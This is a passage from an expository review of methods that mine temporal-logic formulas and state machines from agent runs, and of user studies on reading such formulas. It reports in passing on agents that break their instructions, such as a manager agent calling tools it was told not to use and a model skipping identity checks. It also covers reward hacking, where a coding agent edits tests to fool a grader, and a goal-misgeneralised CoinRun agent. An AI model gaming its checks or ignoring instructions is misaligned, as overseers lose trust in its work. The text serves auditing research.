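5. **Search for counterexamples.** Replace the yes-or-no verdict with a margin, such as the robot's smallest distance from wet floor during a run. If three starting positions give margins of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.1 metres, try more positions near the third, and continue until the robot touches wet floor or the budget runs out. For a language-model agent, vary the customer's requests and keep the versions that bring it closest to breaking the rule.

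A single counterexample refutes a claim of "never" but not a claim of "in at most 1% of runs", because the search deliberately picks difficult cases, and the share of violations among them is not an estimate of the usual rate. For the same reason, a search that finds no violations gives no upper bound on the usual rate, so the investigator should report which conditions the search covered and how many runs it used. If the robot crosses wet floor when the door is shut, the formula needs a new condition about the door, and the revised formula needs to be tested on fresh runs.

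## Do mined descriptions reveal strategies that nobody intended?

An agent's designers may learn nothing new from a formula even if it passes every test in the previous section. For example, "it eventually delivers" may hold in every building and in any weather, but the designers trained the robot to deliver. Mining would be far more useful if it produced formulas that describe real behaviour nobody asked for or had noticed, such as F w for the robot whose training rewarded speed.

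Before looking for unintended strategies, researchers usually run an easier test. They choose different goals, train agents for each, give a miner only the resulting behaviour and check whether it recovers the difference between the goals. A method that fails this test is unlikely to find differences that nobody planned.

### Comparing policies instead of runs

In a random environment, there may be no formula that is true of all of one policy's runs and false of all of another's. On slippery ice, for example, a careful robot sometimes slides into a hole and a reckless one sometimes gets across. Roy and colleagues' method for stochastic systems, which supplied the earlier coffee example, therefore classifies whole policies rather than single runs. It outputs formulas in probabilistic LTL, where P>0.9[G(not w)] means that a run stays off wet floor with probability above 0.9.

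The method represents each policy as a Markov chain, which lists the possible states and the probability of moving from each state to each other one. Anyone with a complete model of the environment can work this out, because the policy fixes how likely each action is and the environment fixes how likely each result is. The learner receives some chains as positive examples and others as negative ones, and searches as follows:

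1. It lists LTL formulas in order of size. It skips those that simplify to something shorter, such as F F a, and those with more than two temporal operators nested inside one another.
2. For each formula, a model checker computes the exact probability that a run satisfies it in every chain. If the lowest probability among the positive chains exceeds the highest among the negative chains by more than 0.05, the learner returns the formula with a threshold halfway between the two.
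3. If no formula of that size works alone, the learner gives each one the threshold that puts the most chains on the right side. It then joins the ten most promising formulas to the others with "and" or "or", much as Scarlet does.

Suppose G(not w) has probabilities of 0.95 and 0.91 for two careful robots, and 0.55 and 0.30 for two hasty ones. The gap is 0.91 − 0.55 = 0.36, so the learner returns P>0.73[G(not w)].

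Roy and colleagues tested this on an eight-by-eight version of Frozen Lake with two campsites, a and b, and several holes, all labelled h. The player moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side. In each comparison, ten positive policies had learned one goal and ten negative policies had learned a less demanding or different one. Runs never end, so G F a has its original meaning, that the player keeps returning to a forever.

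| Goal of the positive policies | Goal of the negative policies | Learned formula |
|---|---|---|
| reach a and avoid holes | reach a | P>0.76[G(not h)] |
| reach a and avoid holes | five reach a, five avoid holes | P>0.76[(not h) U a] |
| settle at a for good and avoid holes | reach a and avoid holes | P>0.49[F G a] and, equally good, P>0.49[G F a] |
| keep visiting and leaving a, and avoid holes | settle at a for good and avoid holes | P>0.5[G F(not a)] |
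| reach both a and b, and avoid holes | five reach a, five reach b, all avoid holes | P>0.5[F a] and P>0.99[F b] |

Each formula describes something the negative policies lack, and no search took longer than 25 seconds. This is a good result for a test of whether the learner can recover a planted difference.

The careful policies are safer than the first formula suggests, though. The formula means that a run avoids the holes throughout with probability above 0.76, but the experimenters kept a policy only if it achieved its whole goal with probability above 0.99, so the careful policies fall into a hole in fewer than 1% of runs. The 0.76 threshold is halfway between the probabilities for the careful policies and for the best of the other ten, which must therefore avoid the holes in just over half of runs. Reporting those two probabilities would be much more informative than reporting the threshold.

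The ten policies in a group also probably come from one training run, because Roy and colleagues checked the policy after every ten episodes of training and kept the first ten versions that passed. If so, the first row of the table compares two trained agents rather than twenty. A second agent trained for the same goal might have behaved differently.

### Losing the order of events

In another experiment, the positive and negative policies had the same goal but differed in how well they achieved it. One goal was "visit a, then b", or F(a and F b). The good policies achieved it with probability at least 0.95 and the mediocre ones with probability between 0.5 and 0.9.

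With five policies on each side, the learner returned P>0.97[F b]. With larger samples it returned "P>0.94[F a] and P>0.97[F b]", which requires both visits but in either order. Roy and colleagues call the second formula more precise and count it among the expected results. However, it omits the order, which is the only temporal part of the goal. The same omission would matter a great deal for an agent that should check a customer's identity before changing the account.

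This mistake comes from the search, not the sample. The experimenters had sorted the policies by how often they satisfied F(a and F b), so this formula necessarily separates the two groups. It also has size five, the same as the learner's answer. But the learner combines F a and F b while still working on formulas of size two, and from then on it looks only for formulas smaller than five. By the published algorithm, it never tests the right answer. If it kept looking for formulas of equal size, it would print both, and a reader could ask which one describes the policy.

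### The need for a complete model

The learner needs the whole Markov chain, which restricts it to small worlds. The Frozen Lake grid has 64 cells, and all the chains in one comparison had at most about 3,200 states in total. If a robot and ten parcels can each be in any of 100 places, there are 100¹¹ = 10²² states. For a language-model agent, the state includes everything in the conversation so far, and nobody can list every possible conversation. An investigator could estimate a smaller chain from recorded runs, but the model checker's probabilities would then be exact only for the estimated chain.

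The learner ignores any gap of 0.05 or less between two policies' probabilities, so it would never report a habit that appears in one run out of 1,000 as a difference between them. This limit applies even where a complete model provides exact probabilities, which ought to help with rare behaviour.

Roy and colleagues' other case study shows the effect of this tolerance. They compared two versions of a protocol in which parties A and B exchange secrets piece by piece. The learned formula was that B probably learns enough of A's secrets before A learns enough of B's, with a probability threshold that rose from 0.88 to 0.97 as the number of secrets grew. With even more secrets, the learner returned no formula. The threshold is halfway between the two versions' probabilities, and neither can exceed 1, so at a threshold of 0.97 they differed by at most 0.06. With more secrets, the difference probably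 fell below the tolerance rather than disappearing.

### Looking for strategies without a planted answer

All these experiments began with a difference the experimenters had chosen. In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, researchers at SRI International tried to find out what a trained agent was doing without deciding in advance what to look for.

The agent commands a small army in StarCraft II and has to destroy the enemy's command centre. It can attack directly or first capture one of two guarded buildings. Most such buildings provide reinforcements, and one kind, the starport, provides aircraft that the enemy cannot shoot down. The map and the armies vary at random. The researchers recorded 1,000 runs each of the trained agent, an agent that acts at random and a scripted agent that follows six rules, such as "if you have aircraft, attack the command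 centre with only those". The scripted agent served as a check because the researchers knew its strategy.

They didn't look for the smallest formula that separates two agents, because so many conditions in this game never change that the smallest formula is always trivial. Their method works as follows:

1. It turns each run into a list of numbers. These record how often various conditions held, with more weight on early steps, and how closely one kind of action tended to follow another.
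2. It groups runs with similar numbers into clusters. A standard score for how distinct the clusters are gave four for the scripted agent and four for the trained one.
3. For each cluster, it fills in two templates. One is "at some point condition C holds, and the agent then does A for the next d steps". The other is "at some point the agent starts doing A and continues until goal G comes about". The action need only occur on a chosen share of the steps, from 70% to 100%, because trained agents rarely do anything without exception.
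4. It ranks the results by contrast with the random agent, using the same divergence as Xu and colleagues. It rejects any formula that the random agent satisfies more often, which avoids the problem of high scores for formulas the agent nearly always breaks.

The table shows four of the rules for the scripted agent, with the share of runs in the cluster that satisfy each one.

| Rule | Scripted agent | Random agent |
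|---|---|---|
| It has aircraft, and they target the command centre for the next 60 steps | 100% | 0% |
| The command centre has no defenders, and ground units target it for the next 60 steps | 78% | 1% |
| There is no enemy starport, and ground units do nothing for the next 200 steps | 44% | 0% |
| Its army is stronger than the enemy's, and ground units target the command centre for the next 50 steps | 2% | 0% |

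The first three match the script well. The researchers also take the fourth as evidence that the method recovered the script's comparison of strengths, but 2% of that cluster is only about five runs. They had chosen the 51 features partly with the scripted rules in mind, so the vocabulary already contained much of what the method was supposed to find.

These rules are weaker than they look, because the template begins with "at some point". The first rule requires only one moment in a run when the agent has aircraft and goes on to attack with them. A reader would naturally take it to mean that the agent goes on to attack whenever it has aircraft, but that stronger claim needs a different formula, written with G ("always") and "implies".

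The scores also exaggerate the importance of anything the random agent never did. The published values imply that the researchers replaced a rate of zero with one in ten billion. As a result, a rule that holds in half the runs of a cluster and in none of the random runs scores 10.8, while a rule that holds in every run of the cluster and 1% of the random runs scores only 4.6. But a rule with a true rate of 0.3% could still hold in none of 1,000 random runs. At that rate, the first rule would score 2.2 and rank below the second.

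### What the trained agent was doing

The trained agent destroyed the command centre in only 13% of its runs, compared with 52% for the scripted agent and 4% for the random one. In its largest cluster, of 535 runs, its units typically approached one of the guarded buildings, attacked, and then wandered around the middle of the map. In a second cluster, of 158 runs, it captured the starport and sent the aircraft against the command centre. The mined rules describe this sequence, which nobody had programmed into the agent, but the researchers had put the starport in the game to reward exactly this plan.

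They present one other sequence as interesting, in which the agent first destroys a guarded building and then attacks the tanks that defend the command centre. They attribute it to a cluster of 205 runs, but this appears to be a mistake. Every rate they report for the agent in that cluster is either 100% or 50%, as one would expect from two runs. The rates printed for the cluster of two runs include 96%, 99% and 85%, which two runs can't produce. The labels of the two clusters were probably swapped, in which case the rule about the tanks rests on a single run.

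Wandering is the best candidate for a strategy that nobody intended. The reward penalized every lost unit. The trained agent lost its whole army in 24% of runs, compared with 63% for the random agent, and it ran out of time in 64% of its runs. An agent that had learned to keep its units away from the enemy until time ran out would produce similar results.

The researchers reject this kind of explanation. They argue that the wandering shows indecision, because a purposeful behaviour would have appeared among the mined rules. This reasoning is weak because the method could express only two kinds of rule, and neither very naturally fits a policy of staying away from enemies for most of a run. A better test would be to train another agent with no penalty for lost units and see whether it wanders less.

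The researchers found the trained agent's most distinctive habit in replays and pictures of its movements. After capturing the starport, it often pulled its ground units back from the enemy and left the fighting to the aircraft. The clustering helped by grouping these runs for the researchers to watch, but they don't report a formula for the retreat.

### Finite-state machines and formulas

Several groups have studied language-model agents by building finite-state machines from their runs. Each machine has a start state and labelled moves to other states, and it accepts a run if it has a move for every step.

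Suppose each of the delivery robot's runs repeats the sequence "drive, pick up, drive, deliver". The simplest machine has a start state and one state for each activity, so its state records only what the robot did last. Its moves are:

- from the start to "drive";
- from "drive" to "pick up" or "deliver";
- from "pick up" to "drive";
- from "deliver" to "drive".

This machine accepts every recorded run, but it also accepts "drive, pick up, drive, pick up, drive, deliver", in which the robot takes a second parcel before delivering the first. To exclude this run, the machine needs two driving states, one with a parcel and one without. The formula G(p implies X((not p) U d)) excludes this run without listing anything else the robot does.

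Any LTL formula can be turned into a machine that accepts exactly the traces on which the formula is true. One way to build the machine is to take the rewriting procedure of Alamdari and colleagues and make each formula it can produce a state. For F(p and X F d), the states are the formula itself, F d and "true", and the machine accepts a run that ends in "true". Roy and colleagues use a version of this translation for infinite runs, because their model checker has to track the state of the formula alongside the state of the policy.

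The reverse is not always possible, since a two-state machine can check whether a run has an even number of steps, which LTL cannot express. Even where both forms exist, one may be far larger than the other. "Ten different events all happen, in any order" is a formula of size 29, but a machine that reads the run one step at a time needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states to track which events have occurred.

A formula isolates one regularity, so it is the better choice for a claim such as "a delivery follows every pickup". A machine whose runs may stop in any state, like the simple one above, can't express that claim because it can't require that something eventually happens. But a machine shows the agent's whole range of behavior at once, including loops and points where the runs divide, and each move can be labeled with its frequency.

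### One machine for many agents

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built the simplest kind of state machine from twelve public collections of runs by language-model agents. The agents wrote code, browsed the web, operated desktop computers and served customers. The machines had between 7 and 43 states. The method always creates one state per type of activity plus a start state, so the small size isn't a discovery about the agents.

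Cho and colleagues then tested the machines on held-out runs. They measured replay fitness, the share of a run's steps that a machine can follow before it reaches one it doesn't allow. Fitness averaged at least 0.997 in every collection. The machines don't accept every sequence, since they rejected all sequences of random activities and at least 99.9% of real runs whose steps had been shuffled.

The machines are worse at detecting a missing step. When the researchers deleted one activity from a run, the machines rejected between 61% and 98% of the altered runs, depending on the collection, so up to 39% passed as normal. This is a serious gap for anyone auditing an agent, because a skipped safety check is a missing step. A typical example is the identity checks that AgentPex detected o4-mini skipping.

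The machines also omit some of the evidence an investigator most needs. The method removes any move that occurred only once in the data, unless it is the only way out of a state. This makes the diagram tidier, but if an agent once went straight from opening a customer's file to deleting it, the diagram would not show that. The activities are also coarse. For most agents they are little more than tool names, so a coding agent that edits the tests instead of the program may produce the same sequence as one that does its job.

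Replay fitness did not predict whether a run would fail. Cho and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Fitness alone scored about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Failed and successful runs mostly use the same moves. A classifier scored up to 0.94 when it also received details such as how often a run visited each state, how long the messages were and how improbable the moves were.

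The researchers combined four language models' runs on one collection of customer-service tasks into a single machine. It replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000, which they take as evidence that the surrounding software shapes the structure of behaviour more than the model does. But a machine built from all four models' runs contains nearly every move they made, so a high score was almost guaranteed. The separate machines built for each model are better evidence, because they shared 80% to 92% of their transitions. A fairer test would be to build the machine from three models' runs and replay the fourth's.

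### Habits that identify an agent

Agents that make the same moves can still differ greatly in how often they make them. Oderinwale compared ten coding agents on the same software tasks using ProcGrep, a library that represents each run as a sequence of actions. A classifier given only these action patterns correctly identified the agent behind an unseen run 85.7% of the time. The study reports chance accuracy as 11.1%, or one in nine, although it lists ten agents.

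Some of the ten agents are easy to recognise. Each consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that supplies the model's tools and determines when to call it. One scaffold, Agentless, follows a nearly fixed procedure of 13 steps, so its runs look unlike any others. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which shared a scaffold, were the hardest pair to tell apart.

Oderinwale also looked for pairs of consecutive actions that are unusually common in one agent's runs. The table gives four of them.

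| Agent | Characteristic pair | Frequency relative to the baseline | Share of the agent's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARS scaffold with DeepSeek-R1 | search, then create a file | 31.6 times | 2% |
| Moatless scaffold with DeepSeek-V3 | edit, then submit | 15.7 times | 6% |
| Claude 4 | read a file, then read a file | 5.0 times | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 | run a test, then edit | 2.5 times | 12% |

These habits are real, and probably nobody designed Claude 4 to spend most of its time reading one file after another. Ordinary LTL describes them poorly. For example, F(r and X r), where r means "reads a file", is true of a run whether the agent reads two files in a row once or fifty times. Describing frequency requires something more, such as the soft templates from the StarCraft II study or an automaton with numbers on its transitions.

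SWE-agent-LM-32B appears to have picked up a habit from Claude 3.7, whose runs it imitated to learn to write code. Both models have the same characteristic pair of actions, creating a file and then running a test. Oderinwale compares agents' action frequencies using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical frequencies and 1 bit for agents with no actions in common. The divergence between this teacher and student was 0.25 bits, compared with about 0.52 between generations of the same model family and 0.53 for the same model in two scaffolds. The developers wanted the student to learn the teacher's skills, and probably gave little thought to whether it would also learn to order its actions as the teacher did.

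Another result looks like an unintended strategy but is more likely a labelling problem. Claude 3.5 was recorded running a test within five steps of an edit in 90% of its runs. Claude 4, the best agent, was recorded doing so in 0%, even though it solved 59% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 solved only 24%. Oderinwale reports that the newer Claude models do much of their work through the command line, where a test may not get the label "run a test". The Moatless agent also scored 0%, although elsewhere in the study it spends a large proportion of its steps on testing. Researchers should read a few of an agent's runs before reporting that it skips its tests.

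A simpler pattern, at least five edits in a row, has better support. It appeared in 43% of the Moatless agent's runs, and 80% of those runs failed, compared with 59% of the others. In LTL the pattern is F(e and X(e and X(e and X(e and X e)))), where e means "edits". Developers can use it to spot when the agent is in trouble, though it looks more like floundering than a strategy.

### Machines that separate similar situations

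In the machines of Cho and colleagues, all runs that have just done the same thing are in the same state. *ATLAS* instead uses a language model to group the raw steps into types, then arranges the runs in a tree and merges two points only if the runs continue from them in statistically similar ways. With enough data, it could distinguish driving with a parcel from driving without one, because only the first leads to a delivery. The result is a Markov chain, with the probability of each move estimated from the runs.

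The researchers applied it to a language-model agent that tests computer security by trying to gain administrator access to deliberately vulnerable practice machines. They recorded 20 runs on each of 12 machines. In one case, the chain showed that the agent often produced a malformed command after a certain kind of information gathering. It also showed that the agent exploited a usable weakness immediately after finding it in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. The researchers hadn't asked it to keep exploring, and they write that they don't know why it did.

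The numbers are rough. If all 20 runs reached that point once, 30% is six runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 54%. Another chain had 57 states, and since each run had at most 20 steps, it had no more than about seven recorded steps per state on average.

Some evidence suggests that the chains capture more than noise. When the researchers used them to give a much weaker model one hint at a time, its successes rose from 1 run in 60 to 23 in 60. This shows that the chains contain the steps that work, but not that they reveal unintended ones. To make the 57-state chain readable, the researchers kept only the shortest paths to success and removed all loops, which left seven states, but any odd habits were most likely in the part they removed.

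### How many findings were new to the designers?

The clearest surprise came from a toy application in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, by Fournier, Limonad and David, in which a team of three language-model agents did arithmetic. A manager was supposed to delegate the work, a second agent to break the problem into steps, and a calculator to use tools for addition, subtraction and so on. The manager was instructed not to call the tools itself. The researchers ran the team 290 times on the same problem, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, and used process mining, a set of techniques for reconstructing workflows from logs, to diagram which agent called which tool and in what order.

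In most runs, the manager did some of the arithmetic itself. The researchers changed its settings to give it no tools, but it still made some tool calls and stopped only after they rewrote the instructions more strictly. The diagram also showed the calculator sometimes calling a tool for evaluating brackets, though the sum has none. The researchers found in the logs that the language model had been adding them.

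Only the second of these findings needed mining. The manager broke a rule already in its instructions, so anyone checking the instructions one by one, as AgentPex does, would have tested G(not(m and t)), where m means "the manager acts" and t means "an arithmetic tool runs". No instruction covered the brackets, so only a method that describes what the agents do without being told what to look for could find that habit.

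Fournier and colleagues also tried to automate the judgement about what was intended. At one point the runs split, with either the calculator or the manager doing the addition next, and they asked a language model to find the corresponding instruction. It answered that the rule about the order of operations implied the split. The researchers noticed that this was wrong, because the rule only explains why addition comes next, and nothing in the instructions lets the manager do it. For now, a person still has to decide whether the behaviour a miner finds was intended.

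The people who built or studied the agents seem not to have known beforehand about the added brackets, the security agent's detours or the trained army's retreat. The studies found these behaviors using a workflow diagram, a Markov chain and a set of replays. None reports a mined temporal logic formula that exposed a strategy the agent's designers had neither intended nor known about.

Mined formulas may still be able to reveal unintended strategies, because the studies barely tested whether they can. Roy and colleagues planted the differences they looked for, and the trained StarCraft II agent had not learned the game well enough to have many clever tricks. None of the studies used runs known to contain reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its success is measured. Such runs would be a much better test, because they contain a real unintended strategy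 that someone can confirm.

A convincing experiment would keep the flaw secret from the people doing the mining. One team would train a coding agent with a faulty grader, for example one that accepts any program as long as the test file reports success. A second team, knowing only the task, would choose the propositions, mine the runs and write down which formulas they find suspicious. If the agent learned to rewrite the tests, the second team should find F(t and X F s), "it edits a test file and later submits". They could find it only if their propositions distinguished test files from other files. At first, they should also work without a comparison agent trained with a sound grader, since someone investigating a new agent will rarely have one.

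## Do people understand the formulas they are given?

The second team in that experiment could mine the right formula and still misread it. Papers on temporal logic often claim that people can interpret the formulas, but rarely test this. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers that made this claim. Three cited research on human understanding to support it, and none had anyone other than its authors interpret a formula.

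### Judging what a formula guarantees

Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 people. Most came from a volunteer pool open to the public, and some from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems. The test used a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents.

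After some training, each person judged 30 cases. A case consisted of a starting map and an STL formula that constrained the blue team's plans. There were three possible answers:

- valid, because every plan that satisfies the formula wins;
- invalid, because some plan that satisfies the formula loses;
- invalid, because no plan can satisfy the formula.

The formula appeared in symbols, as English text with one condition per line, or as a decision tree like those STL tree learners produce.

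The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would give 33%. But half of the formulas in the pool were valid, so anyone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, above the average.

Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The complexity of the formula had no significant effect either. However, the formulas had between 17 and 49 symbols, so we can infer little about very short ones like G(not w), which has three.

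People who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better (rank correlation 0.28). But the 13 participants who considered themselves familiar with the field were highly confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right.

Participants usually recognised valid formulas, but they also usually approved formulas that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An auditor who reads a mined description this way will miss the bad behaviour that it allows.

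An obvious remedy is to make people look for a losing plan. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this in a follow-up reported in *STL*, in which 55 people each judged ten cases as "valid" or "invalid". Before answering, two of the three groups had to draw routes that satisfied the formula, either three winning routes to answer "valid" or one losing route to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, a program checked that the routes satisfied the formula.

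The group with checking scored 67%, the group without it 66%, and the control group, which drew nothing, 62%. Chance was 50%. The differences were not significant, but the published statistics imply only about 15 people per group, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of ten percentage points. The scoring also worked against the group with checking, because anyone who gave up after three failed routes got no credit even if their final guess was right.

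### Misreading short formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied much shorter formulas in ordinary LTL. Students in a logic course described a formula wrongly in English 23% to 24% of the time, and researchers who had used LTL before did so 15% of the time. Translating English into LTL was harder, with error rates of 47% for students and 28% for researchers.

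Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later ran five more surveys, reported in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Three of them covered LTL on finite traces. The table shows the error rates for three tasks.

| Group | Traces | Checking a trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students, 2023 | finite | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students, 2024 | finite | 3% | 16% | 25% |
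| 24 people from a research symposium and possibly their colleagues | finite | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students before any lecture on LTL | infinite | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students from the same course, after one lecture | infinite | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups received different sets of questions, so small differences between their results mean little. The symposium group included world-class researchers, but many of them answered in a 15-minute slot, while the students answered as homework. In every group, checking whether one trace satisfies a formula was the easiest task and writing a formula was the hardest. Reading a mined formula is closest to the middle task, which even trained people got wrong about one time in six.

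The mistakes follow patterns. The next table gives examples from the two studies, rewritten with the delivery robot's propositions.

| Formula | How people take it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| p implies X d | Every pickup is followed by a delivery at the next step. | This holds for a pickup at the first step. Later pickups are unconstrained. |
| (not w) U d | The robot stays off wet floor until it delivers, but it might never deliver. | It does deliver. |
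| (not w) U d | The robot is on wet floor when it delivers. | The floor may be wet or dry at that step. |
| X X X w | The robot is on wet floor for the next three steps. | It is on wet floor at the fourth step. The steps before that may be wet or dry. |
| F(p and X G(not p)) | The robot picks up exactly one parcel. | After some pickup there are no more, but there may have been others before it. |
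| G(p implies X((not p) and X p)) | Once the robot picks up a parcel, it does so at every second step. | On a finite trace, the robot never picks up a parcel. |

The last formula requires every pickup to be followed by another pickup two steps later, which is impossible once the recording ends. Only a trace without pickups satisfies it, and it does so vacuously. Seven answers in the later study did not account for this. A miner could return the formula for a robot that never picks up a parcel, and a reader could conclude that the robot is always busy.

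Practice may help with such mistakes. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free website that generates multiple-choice questions. The site makes wrong options by changing the right formula to reflect a known misconception, for example by deleting a G. When a user picks a wrong option, the site shows a trace that satisfies only one of the two formulas. After five mistakes, it explains the user's most likely misconception, and later questions focus on that misconception.

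By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. The most common mistake, in 29% of the wrong answers, was to assume a G that wasn't there. These figures are only weak evidence that the misconceptions are widespread, because the site builds its wrong options from the same list of misconceptions. They also can't show whether practice reduces errors.

### From guarantees to predictions

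The capture-the-flag result probably makes people look worse at using descriptions than they are. A reader who knows G(not w) and sees the robot at the edge of a puddle only has to apply the formula to one situation to predict the next move. To judge whether G(not w) guarantees a delivery, the reader has to consider every run the formula allows, including one in which the robot stands still on dry floor the whole time. Participants had to do this second kind of reasoning, with much longer formulas and a map to keep in mind.

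Siu and colleagues reanalysed the trace-checking answers from the 2022 surveys, in which people judged one run at a time. Accuracy was much higher than in capture the flag, though people again had more trouble when the right answer was "no".

But auditors often need to know what a formula guarantees. They might ask whether an agent that obeys it could still delete a customer's file, which is the same kind of question as the one about losing plans. A program can help answer this by searching for a trace that satisfies the formula and contains the deletion, and a person can then examine that trace.

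Examples of this kind seem to help. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool for choosing between several formal expressions that a language model has proposed. Like Roy and Huang's learner, PICK has the user judge examples on which the candidates differ.

They tested it on four problems with regular expressions, a notation for patterns in text, with 50 people in each group. People who chose directly from a list of expressions were right 22% to 62% of the time, depending on the problem. Those who judged examples without seeing the list were right 58% to 84% of the time, and the improvement was significant on three of the four problems. In a separate experiment with LTL, novices who had programming experience and knew some Boolean logic did as well with the tool as people trained in LTL.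 The tool lets people avoid reading the formulas, so someone can end up with the right one and still be unable to say what it means.

### Asking questions through menus

The main reply to the pessimistic results is that people can benefit from temporal logic without reading it. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, present a system that lets people search recordings of an agent for particular behaviour. In their user studies the agent drove a car on a simulated four-lane highway. The system works as follows:

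1. It records many runs and labels every frame with propositions chosen by an expert, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car".
2. The user selects from menus how a clip should start and end, and can add a condition that must stay the same or change along the way.
3. The system turns these choices into an LTL formula. If the car should start in lane 1 behind another car, stop being behind one at some point and finish in lane 4, the formula is "lane1 and behind and F(not behind) and F G lane4", whose last part concerns only the final frame.
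4. It finds stretches of the recordings that satisfy the formula and plays them.

The first study tested whether 40 people without special training could understand the menus. After about ten minutes of instruction, they matched queries with clips or English descriptions in six multiple-choice questions. Amitai and colleagues excluded two people who finished suspiciously fast. On four of the six questions, about 90% of the others chose the right answer from four options.

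About 90% of the wrong answers came from people either confusing "behind" with "in front of" or misunderstanding or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. That condition is the part of a query that most resembles a temporal formula, so the menus don't entirely remove the difficulty.

The second study tested whether people could work out what triggers an agent's fault. The experimenters built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then tried to crash into other cars. Thirteen graduate students watched two clips of this, learned what the fault was and had to identify the trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT. The other five used HIGHLIGHTS, an older method that automatically selects clips of important moments, so they couldn't choose what to watch.

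An answer earned three points for the exact trigger, two for several guesses that included it, one for a partly correct guess and none otherwise. The final answer had to be a single guess.

| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Average score after the two clips | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| People who ended with the exact trigger | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |

Amitai and colleagues see a clear advantage for ASQ-IT, but these numbers support it only weakly. If the two systems were equally good, ASQ-IT would do at least this well on the last row nearly a third of the time. Part of the fall in the HIGHLIGHTS group also comes from the scoring. Three of its members had two points after the first clips because they had listed several guesses, and a single final guess could only raise their score to three or lower it to one or zero.

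The students' behavior is more persuasive than their scores. Users of ASQ-IT could test a guess by requesting clips in which the supposed trigger occurred and others in which it didn't. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had the right trigger among their first guesses but then abandoned it for a vaguer one. They complained that they couldn't get the clips they needed to rule anything out.

Even so, half of the ASQ-IT users didn't find the trigger, although they all knew there was a fault and what it looked like. Someone auditing a new agent has to think of a suspicious behaviour before searching for it. A mined formula could serve as the first query, and ASQ-IT could then play runs that satisfy it and runs that break it. Amitai and colleagues didn't test this combination, and their participants never had to read a formula.

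### A test of mined descriptions

The natural test of a mined description is whether it helps people predict behaviour they haven't seen. The mining studies described earlier tested their formulas on traces rather than on readers. An experiment with the delivery robot could go as follows:

1. Mine a formula and check it on fresh runs, so that a bad formula doesn't count against the readers.
2. Show everyone the same few clips of the robot. Give one group the formula as well, a second group an English version, and a third group extra clips that take as long to watch. Give a fourth group a formula mined from a different robot.
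3. Show each person 20 new situations, paused before the robot acts. Ask what it will do next and how sure they are.
4. Compare the predictions with what the robot actually did.

The situations have to be ones where common sense isn't enough to predict what the robot will do. If the robot delivers its parcel in 97% of runs, people will predict a delivery without any formula. A puddle on the shortest route is a better case, because many people would expect the robot to drive straight through. There should also be some situations that the formula doesn't settle, such as a choice between two dry corridors, where a good reader should be unsure.

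The experimenters can separate errors in the formula from errors in reading it by having a program compute what the formula implies in each situation. Suppose G(not w) implies a prediction in 12 of the 20 situations, and 11 of those predictions are correct. A reader whose predictions match the formula's in only 7 of the 12 has misunderstood or ignored it, and better mining wouldn't fix the problem.

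Confidence matters because an explanation can make people feel that they understand a system without improving their performance. Hurley and colleagues note this pattern in a review of research on explainable AI. If the fourth group becomes as confident as the first, the feeling of understanding doesn't depend on having the right formula.

Such an experiment would need only about 36 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups, if individual scores vary as much as they did in Hurley and colleagues' study.

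## What do formulas add to the study of a network's internals?

Someone who reads G(not w) correctly can still mispredict the robot in an unfamiliar building, because the formula doesn't explain why the robot avoids water. To find out why, researchers examine the network's activations (the numbers its units produce while processing an input) and its weights (the numbers fixed by training). They can then change an activation and see whether the agent acts differently. If the robot's choices depend on the shine of water, researchers can predict that it will drive into a dull puddle.

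Studying a network's internals requires access to the network and a lot of labour, and each study of game-playing agents below covers a small network in a single game. It is also hard to get from an activation at one step to a claim about a whole run, such as "a delivery follows every pickup". Formulas can express such claims directly, and a miner needs only the logs to find them.

### Two goals that fit the same runs

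In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the run. The coin was at the right end of every training level, next to a wall.

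The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but used them to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

Let c mean "touches the coin" and e mean "reaches the right-hand end". In the training levels c and e are true at the same steps, so replacing one with the other in any formula changes neither its size nor its truth value on any trace. No learner can therefore choose between F c ("eventually touches the coin") and F e ("eventually reaches the right-hand end"), however many runs it receives from those levels. A miner such as Bolt would keep only one of them, so a reader might see F c with no sign that F e fits the runs equally well.

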